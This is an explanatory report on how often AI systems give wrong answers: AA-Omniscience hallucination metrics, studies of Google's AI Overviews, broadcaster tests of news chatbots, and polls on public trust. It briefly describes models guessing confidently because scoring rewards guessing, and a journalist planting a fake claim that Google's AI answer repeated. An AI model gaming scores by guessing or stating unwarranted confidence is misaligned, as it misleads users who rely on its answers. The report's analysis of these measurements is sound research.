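*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 6,000 questions that an AI agent drew up from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The agent rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions, and trial runs on leading models helped keep the set difficult. Each question has one short answer that only an expert in the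 field should know. One question asks which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

Models take the test without web search or documents. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then sorts the replies into four groups. For example, the answer key gives the energy content of one kind of coke as 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted.

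If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, and N is the total, the three measures are:

- Accuracy = c / N, the share of all questions that the model got right.
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right.
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / N, which adds a point for each right answer and takes one away for each wrong answer.

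The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer, though it is easily misread as the share of answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the leader in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so out of 100 questions the model got 79 right and about 12 wrong. On the other nine it declined or was only partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, or 12 of the 21 questions it failed to get right. But of the roughly 91 answers that were plainly right or wrong, only 13% were wrong, and that figure is more relevant to someone who has just received an answer from the model.

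The table shows the same calculation for three older models. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for Gemini 3 Pro from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
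|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 and declined most of the questions, but when either model gave an answer, it was wrong more than half the time. Jackson and colleagues put Haiku in a group with "lower knowledge and higher reliability" and suggest using such models where they can pass hard questions to a search tool. The label makes sense for that use, but it would mislead someone who only reads Haiku's answers.

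Google's models have changed the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate 38 points below Gemini 3's, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and Gemini 4 Argon, from September 2026, has a rate of just 4%. Whatever its accuracy, Argon therefore gives at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. In exchange, it answers fewer questions. The top three net scores all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64, so Argon's net score is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy can therefore be at most about 66%. If its accuracy were 60%, for example, it would get fewer than 2 questions in 100 wrong and leave 38 without a full answer, and under 3% of its answers would be false.

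A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) places Argon level with GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability and attributes the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

All these figures have improved very quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test came out in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 57%. The 79% comes from version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 after removing questions that no longer separated good models from weak ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 39% to 79% probably understates the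 progress.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain the rise either. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions (originally 600) and keeps the others private. If models had learned the published answers in training, they would do better on those questions, but across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

The error rates are still a poor guide to everyday use, because the test's makers looked for questions that models would struggle with. Like Humanity's Last Exam, the test also has no human baseline.

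### Why models guess

Jackson and colleagues take their explanation of guessing from Kalai and colleagues (2025), who trace it to how people mark tests. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on them are training them to guess.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average and ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gives about 36 false answers.

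The obvious remedy is to take points away for wrong answers, and a short calculation gives the right number of points. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect to earn

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is more than zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). Now suppose the examiner wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold t. Setting k / (1 + k) equal to t and solving for k gives

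k = t / (1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer should be 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, 9 points at 90%, and 99 points at 99%.

AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. That is a lenient standard for, say, a question about combining two drugs. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − (9 × 12), or −29, which is worse than declining every question. Gemini 4 Argon would score above zero as long as its accuracy was over 27%, which it almost certainly is. The order of the two models therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and no single ranking can be right for all users. (Fable might also decline more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty.)

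A penalty also cannot help a model that is equally sure of its true and false answers, because such a model can only answer everything or decline everything. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have ranked fourth by net score out of the 36 they tested.

### Google's AI Overviews

Retrieval should reduce errors, since a system that can look up the Privy Council case doesn't need to recall it. But the system still needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that is asked about "MCP", a standard for connecting AI systems to other software, and searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol".

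Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini models, above many of its search results. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald, reports a test that the start-up Oumi ran at the Times's request, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The overviews were correct for 85% of the searches in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

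Looking things up seems to account for much of this accuracy. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked on its own. A human annotator scored 94.4% on a sample of SimpleQA's questions, so the overviews seem to be only slightly less accurate than a person who takes the time to search.

Some of the remaining errors occurred even though the search found the right page. When asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the system linked to the organisation's list of inductees, which includes him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. In other cases the sources were bad. One overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook page that gave no date, an inexact travel blog and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

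The overviews became harder to check as they became more accurate. The linked sources failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Oumi gives 39% for February and describes only those overviews as trustworthy.

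That description is too harsh, because "unsupported" does not mean false. Oumi's software split each overview into separate claims and compared them with the passages Google had marked in the linked pages. One detail missing from those passages was enough for the whole overview to fail, even if the detail was true or appeared elsewhere on the same page. Oumi calls every unsupported claim a hallucination, whether or not it is false. Still, a reader who checks an overview quickly will often not find everything in the passage Google points to.

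A Google spokesperson objected to the study, saying that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions are unlike what people actually search for. The wrong answers make little difference, because Gemini models' scores on the original set are within about three points of their scores on the corrected set that Google prefers, as Oumi points out. The second objection is more serious because, as The Decoder notes, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed. Ordinary searches are probably easier, with a lower error rate.

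The Times also multiplied Oumi's error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to estimate that there are tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This estimate is unreliable because it wrongly assumes that every search produces an overview and that every search is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

Oumi's study had weaknesses too. It used one AI model to judge whether the answers were correct and another to judge whether the sources supported them. Its published example of a human check covers 25 overviews, and the second model made few mistakes in that sample. The study also didn't test deliberate manipulation. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcaster, published a blog post naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship he had invented. A day later, Google's AI answer put him first. Google replied that most examples like this involve searches nobody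 would really make.

### Chatbots and the news

News is a hard test of retrieval because the facts are newer than the model's training data and may change during the day. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes one of the largest studies, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

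Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. That figure includes more than factual errors, because the journalists also checked whether the sources supported the claims, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own and whether it gave enough context. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Accuracy was a significant issue in 20% of answers, and the rates for all four assistants were between 18% and 22%. Gemini had significant issues of any kind in 76% of its answers, much more than the others, almost entirely because of its sourcing.

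Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. When asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. The share of answers with significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

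The design may have made the sourcing results worse than an ordinary user would see. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which some assistants could not easily reach. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences, and EBU (2025) records that they were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Their journalists decided which problems counted as significant. Naming a dead man as Pope is still a serious error, but other reviewers might have judged some answers differently.

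The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time:

| Significant issues in BBC answers | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall from 51% to 37% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be, because there were so few answers. The first round used paid or business versions of several assistants and the second used free ones, so the products may have improved more than the table shows.

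The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat its research regularly, but it does not appear to have published another round. Other researchers have since tested newer systems on the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in subject. It tested six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February 2026, using a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots chose the right answer 88.1% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best at 95.6%, although it had written the questions. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%.

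Real users don't supply five possible answers, and when the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Accuracy was also about 10 points lower in Hindi than in any other language. Over 70% of all errors came from failing to find a relevant source or from finding a different source with different details, so some of the "errors" are disagreements between sources. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the share at 10–12%. A chatbot that relied on the English sources got no credit, even though it reported them faithfully.

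*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test by the company Forum AI and university researchers, allows longer answers. In May 2026, it put 3,135 questions about politics and current events to four models with web search. One AI system extracted the factual claims from each answer, and another checked each one, using the web where necessary.

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with at least one false claim |
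|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

A small error rate per claim adds up over a long answer. If each of 17 claims had an independent 4.3% chance of being false, 53% of answers would contain at least one false claim. The actual figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 41%, which suggests that false claims tend to occur in the same answers. Grok had more answers with false claims than Claude because its answers were longer, although a smaller share of its claims were false.

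These results are less precise than their decimals suggest. Experienced fact-checkers agreed only moderately about which claims were false (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They mostly differed over how strict to be, such as whether the evidence justified writing "most states". The AI checker was stricter, and Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the claims it marked false were neither wrong nor reasonably open to doubt. This imprecision is too small to explain GPT-5.5's lead.

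Summarising an article is easier than answering a question about the news, because the system already has the source. Even then, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) reports that the source article fully supported only 82.8% of the sentences in AI summaries. The researchers consider this better than people feared.

The product can affect accuracy as much as the model does. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Someone who reads only Google's AI summary may therefore get a less reliable answer than someone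 who asks a chatbot the same question.

### Do the answers show any doubt?

Some models decline a large share of questions under AA-Omniscience's instructions, but the assistants in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. NewsGuard linked the change to a rise in false information.

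The EBU's journalists found that assistants also rarely expressed doubt when they did answer. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini had given an explanation when the accurate answer was that nobody knew yet. Telling models to say when they are uncertain may not solve the problem. Wilde and colleagues gave all four models that instruction, and between 9% and 43% of the answers still contained a false claim.

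Users often introduce the error themselves by misremembering a detail. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues changed a fact in some of their questions to create a false premise. The correct response was to point out the mistake. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. When this happens, the user gets a confident answer that seems to confirm their mistake.

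Citations are not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In the same study, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of six chatbots for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, and ranked third. Across the six chatbots, there was no clear relationship between citation rate and accuracy, though six is a small sample.

Asking a chatbot the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes putting 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some chatbots presented outdated rules as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and in a handful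 of cases the answer changed from one day to the next. If a chatbot gives two incompatible answers to a question whose facts have not changed, at least one is wrong, but someone who asks only once can't see the conflict.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared

The studies count errors differently. Suppose a chatbot correctly dates the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1986, then adds 14 other statements about the museum, one of which is false. Oumi would count the answer as correct, because it checked only the fact the question asked for. Wilde and colleagues would count the whole answer as flawed, but would also record that only 1 of its 15 claims, or 7%, was false. In the EBU study, the result would depend on whether a journalist thought the mistake was significant. Suzgun and colleagues' main test could not have detected the error, because the chatbot only had to choose an option.

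| Study | Systems | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 without web search, December 2026 | A wrong answer to an expert-level question | About 12% |
| Oumi | Google's AI Overviews, February 2026 | A wrong answer to the question asked | 9% |
| EBU | Four free assistants, mid-2025 | A significant accuracy problem anywhere in the answer | 20% |
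| Suzgun and colleagues | Six chatbots, February 2026 | The wrong option out of five | 12% |
| Wilde and colleagues | Four models with web search, May 2026 | At least one false claim in the answer | 9–43% |
| Wilde and colleagues | The same four models | A false claim, out of all claims | 1–4% |
| *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* | AI browsers, 2026 | A sentence that the source article does not fully support | 17% |

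The questions also differ. Artificial Analysis and Oumi used questions that had already proved difficult for models, the EBU used real audience questions, and Suzgun and colleagues asked about details in that day's articles. The difference between the EBU's 20% and Oumi's 9% does not show that errors halved between 2025 and 2026.

Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they show improvement. The error rate of AI Overviews on Oumi's questions fell from 15% to 9% in four months, and the BBC found fewer significant issues in its second round. But not everything users need improved, since the overviews' links supported fewer of the correct answers and the assistants in the BBC's test almost stopped declining questions.

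## How many people use AI for information, and how far do they say they trust it?

The harm done by wrong AI answers depends on how many people receive and believe them. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults about their use of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them use chatbots and about a quarter do so every day. In August 2024, a third said they had ever used one.

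### What people use it for

Looking for information was the most common use Pew asked about. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), give each use as a share of all adults and as a share of chatbot users:

| Ever use a chatbot for | All adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
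| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |

One in five adults asks AI for medical advice, which is more than 50 million people. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, reports the same 20% as Pew, which did most of its interviewing online. Chatbot use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over.

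Many people also get AI answers without seeking them, in the summaries above search results. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries and another 10% weren't sure. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 59% of respondents to a second Pew survey, in August, said they came across the summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy points out that some of that rise may come from people noticing the summaries more.

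Estimates of how many adults get news from AI chatbots depend heavily on how the pollster asks. In February, 13% said yes when Pew asked whether they ever did. In August, Pew asked how often they did, and 3% said often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). That means 35% did so at least rarely, but the share is unlikely to have nearly tripled in six months. More probably, people who rarely get news this way had answered no to the simpler question. The August scale is a safer guide to the trend because Pew had also used it in 2025. On that scale, the share getting news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15%. Even fewer adults, 8%, seem to use chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

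Estimates of daily chatbot use vary widely. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 11% of US adults used chatbots daily in the summer of 2026, up from 6% in 2024. Pew's figure in February was 24%. AP-NORC's survey was about where people get information, so some respondents may have left out their other uses, but this explanation is a guess.

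*AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a survey of nine countries by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. In the survey, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, compared with 24% in 2025. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, because the 2025 survey covered only six of those countries (Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 2025).

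AI companies' own records are the best source for worldwide usage numbers. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's data to count about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. About a quarter of their messages were requests for information, up from 14% a year before, and a slightly larger share were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or health advice. These figures are more than a year old and cover one company's product, so the total number of AI users today is surely higher.

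### How much trust do people report?

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 5% of US adults had a lot of trust in information from AI and 45% had some. These figures could support a headline that half of Americans trust AI, or one that hardly any trust it a lot. Other polls also found a large group of people with moderate trust. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked how confident people were that AI information is reliable and factual. Inland News Today's *Americans increasingly say they see AI summaries in search results* (2026), a reprint of Eddy's article, reports Pew's results on search summaries.

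| Survey | What people judged | Strong trust | Middle | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | Information provided by AI | 5% (a lot) | 45% (some) | 50% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Information generated by AI | 21% (most or almost all of the time) | 49% (only some of the time) | 27% (hardly ever) |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | Information from chatbots or AI search results | 9% (extremely or very confident) | About 42% | 49% |
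| Inland News Today, reprinting Pew, August 2026 | AI search summaries, among people who have seen them | 7% (a lot) | 51% (some) | 41% |

Quinnipiac reports the highest figure for strong trust, partly because "most of the time" is an easier standard than "a lot". Only 3% chose "almost all of the time".

None of these questions can show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because none asks for anything comparable to an accuracy rate. Someone who has "some" trust might expect six right answers in ten, or nine. Quinnipiac's wording comes closest to allowing a comparison. Google's AI Overviews got about nine in ten of Oumi's factual questions right, so for questions like those, "most of the time" would be the correct answer, and the 76% who chose something lower were too pessimistic. But Quinnipiac had described AI earlier in the interview as technology that creates images as well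 as text, so some people may have been thinking of fake photographs. Some may also have taken "can trust" to mean "can use without checking".

In the same poll, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. In that case, 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% would want both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, sees this as a sign of how little people trust AI. His interpretation fits the 14% well enough, since they chose the reader they had been told to assume was less accurate. But wanting both need not show distrust, because a second reader may catch mistakes that the first one misses. Patients might ask for a second human reader for the same reason.

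People also trust chatbots less than the sources chatbots might replace. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its survey of dozens of countries, reports that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. In the UK, where use is low, Press Gazette reports that only 6% of people trust chatbot answers.

### Why people use answers they do not fully trust

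In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, and 21% trusted its information at least most of the time. Even if all of the 21% had used AI this way, at least 30% of adults, well over half of those users, had done so without trusting it most of the time.

People can have good reasons to use AI they don't fully trust, though Chetan Jaiswal, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls this a striking contradiction. A person who is curious about the history of their street loses little if the answer is wrong, and can treat it as a first idea of what to look for. Others may want to save time. In a Reuters Institute survey, 39% of people who get news from chatbots said they do so because it is faster than other ways of getting news.

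Convenience can outweigh a clear preference for human expertise. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for an hour or more each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human source and one from an AI system. Some explanations contained deliberate mistakes. The researchers first hid the sources, then labelled them correctly in one round and swapped the labels in another. They asked the students to think aloud as they chose.

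The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because these people had taught the subject and knew where students get stuck. But the students often avoided asking them for fear of being a bother or looking incompetent. They thought AI made things up and was bad at maths, but they used it a great deal because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student who knew that AI makes mistakes said they used it "way more than I probably should".

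From this, Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently, with trust depending on judgements of competence and reliance depending on access and embarrassment. Eight interviews can show that this happens but not how common it is, and the researchers relied on students' descriptions of their own habits. The conclusion also goes further than the evidence. A student might think a teaching assistant is right 95% of the time and a chatbot 80% of the time, and still ask the chatbot at two in the morning because the assistant is asleep. Trust still matters in that decision, because the same student would probably wait until morning if they thought the chatbot was right only 20% of the time.

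Surveys of larger groups also count against the idea that use and trust are fully independent, because people who trust AI more use it more. This is compatible with what the students said. They were choosing between two sources, and picked the one they trusted less because it was easier to ask. The surveys compare different people's trust in AI, which is about equally easy for all of them to reach. Trust can therefore help explain why some people ask a chatbot more often than others, even if people ask it instead of an expert because it is convenient.

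### Why do users trust AI more than non-users?

In surveys that compare them, AI users say they trust AI information much more than non-users do. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In NORC's survey, 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives have some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it.

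This has at least three possible explanations. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are mostly right, in which case their trust has some basis and non-users haven't learned this yet. People who already trusted AI may have been the first to use it, so using it didn't change their minds. Or use may itself increase trust, whether or not the answers are right, because AI becomes familiar and its replies are fluent and friendly. In that case, the growth in use is a reason to worry.

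NORC leans towards the view that using AI builds trust in it, writing that "familiarity with AI appears to build confidence", though it thinks trust also encourages use. Its data can't support the claim that use builds trust, because it measured trust only once, in November 2025. Different histories of use and trust can produce the same results in a cross-sectional survey, which questions people at a single point in time.

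Suppose 50 out of 100 people trust AI before they have ever used it. Forty of them start using it, along with ten of the sceptics, and nobody changes their mind. A pollster will then find that 80% of users and 20% of non-users trust AI. Now suppose only 20 of the 100 trusted AI at the start, and 50 people start using it for reasons unrelated to trust, such as an employer's decision. Ten of these 50 already trust it, and 30 of the other 40 come to trust it through use. The pollster will again find that 80% of users and 20% of non-users trust AI.

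The Reuters Institute's percentages can also be used to compare people who trust chatbot news with people who don't. About one person in ten uses chatbots for news, so out of 100 people, roughly 4 use and trust chatbot news, 6 use it without trusting it, 15 trust it without using it, and 75 do neither. More than three-quarters of the people who trust chatbot news don't get any news that way. About 22% of them do, compared with 7% of everyone else. Someone who saw only the 22% and 7% figures would naturally conclude that trust leads to use.

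A Pew survey offers some direct evidence that distrust keeps people from using chatbots. Of the American adults who don't use them, 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information, and another 30% called this a minor reason. Lack of interest (60%) and privacy (54%) were more common major reasons. People also don't always know why they haven't done something.

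Education and income could also account for part of the gap. In NORC's survey, 78% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI personally and 61% trusted it at least somewhat. Among people who had not gone beyond high school, 50% used it and 41% trusted it. If education makes people more likely both to use AI and to trust it, users will trust it more on average even if neither use nor trust affects the other. NORC's tables break down results by one characteristic at a time, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain among people with similar education.

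Trends over time offer weak evidence on whether using AI raises trust. If taking up AI moved people from the trust level of NORC's non-users to that of its occasional users, the share with at least some trust would rise by 36 points among new users. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, so trust in the whole population should have risen by about 5 points. The share who trusted AI information at least some of the time was 73% in the first poll (Quinnipiac University, 2025) and 70% in the second, a change within the polls' margins of error.

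That fits best with the idea that trusting people adopt AI first, but opinion of AI was also worsening for other reasons. The share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% over the same period, which could have hidden a positive effect of use. Other polls show trust rising. Among people who had seen AI search summaries, the share with at least some trust in them rose from 53% to 58% in a year, and AP-NORC's measure of confidence has improved somewhat since 2024.

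To separate the explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they start using AI. Giving some people access at random would be better, because it would remove the effect of people choosing whether to use AI. To tell justified trust from mere familiarity, researchers would also need a record of which answers were right, which experiments can supply but opinion polls can't.

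NORC found that adults aged 30 to 44 trusted AI least, and suggested this was because they are old enough to have seen technology bubbles burst, but its survey didn't test that explanation. In Quinnipiac's poll four months later, millennials, who are nearly the same age group, were among the most trusting. 25% of them trusted AI information most or almost all of the time, compared with 21% of adults overall. The two polls used different questions and samples, so the dip in NORC's results may be only chance.

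### Do people check the answers?

Imperfect trust does less harm if people check what they read, but one widely repeated figure suggests that few people regularly do. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute found that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, while only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. A reader would take this to mean that the other 96% look at a source rarely or only sometimes.

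The 44% is a share of people who use chatbots for news, while the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 countries. Only 9% of those surveyed use chatbots for news, so 4% of everyone is about 44% of users. Press Gazette gives the share of users as 42%, and rounding explains the difference. The Reuters Institute reasonably counted everyone so that it could compare platforms with very different numbers of users, but the comparison shows little about people's habits. Its 19% figure for search engines is higher mostly because far more people get news through search.

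About two in five users say they always or often click through to sources. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good. Most people think they ought to check sources, so the figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

Records of behaviour suggest that people click much less. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed what Google users did in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

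These numbers can't disprove the Reuters Institute's, because they measure searches rather than people, and people who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in news. The searches that produce a summary may also be simpler, with less need to read further. But if two-fifths of people who read AI summaries often clicked on the sources, the click rate would be far higher than one visit in a hundred. Until someone records how often chatbot users click on links, the 42% is better treated as the share of people who believe they often check sources.

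Among chatbot users who click through, 51% say they want more detail, so a click doesn't always mean they are checking the answer. They are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify the news, which suggests that some of them doubt what they read. A third of people who get news from chatbots also ask them how reliable a news source is. That may be useful, but it means relying on the chatbot to assess the sources they might use to check its answers. In AP-NORC's survey, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

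Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. People can only report the errors they notice, and they may be wrong about which statements are errors, so this figure is neither an error rate nor proof that most users are alert. Plainspoke (2026), a news digest, reports that when Pew asked a related question, 29% of these users said they find it easy to tell what is true, 36% said they find it difficult and 34% weren't sure.

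In the EBU's 2025 test of free assistants, a fifth of the answers to news questions had a significant accuracy problem. At that rate, someone who asked ten questions would have had about an 89% chance of getting at least one such answer, assuming errors occurred at random. Newer systems probably do better, and many of the people Pew surveyed rarely use chatbots for news. But some of the 43% who didn't report seeing inaccuracies at least sometimes have presumably believed false answers.

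## Does people's trust follow whether an answer is right?

Opinion polls and chat logs cannot show whether people trust the right answers, so researchers run experiments in which they know which answers are wrong, often because they planted the errors. In several of these experiments, people accepted wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. They were better at telling the two apart when they knew the subject well or learned afterwards which answers had been right.

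### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right. A user has heard that chatbots are right about 80% of the time but can't tell which answers are the good ones. They accept 80 answers at random and choose the other option for the remaining 20. On average, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 64 | 16 | 80 |
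| **Wrong answers** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The user accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 20%. Each question has only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The user therefore finishes with 64 + 4 = 68 correct answers, compared with 80 if they had accepted every AI answer.

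On average, this user's trust matches the system's accuracy, since they accept 80% of its answers and 80% are right. A second user who accepted only the 80 right answers would judge all 100 correctly. If the first user accepted 90 answers at random, under-reliance would fall to 10%, but over-reliance would rise to 90%. To lower both, the user has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

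Researchers call that ability "discrimination" and measure it separately from calibration. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0.5, and someone who always can scores 1.

### What people can tell from a single answer

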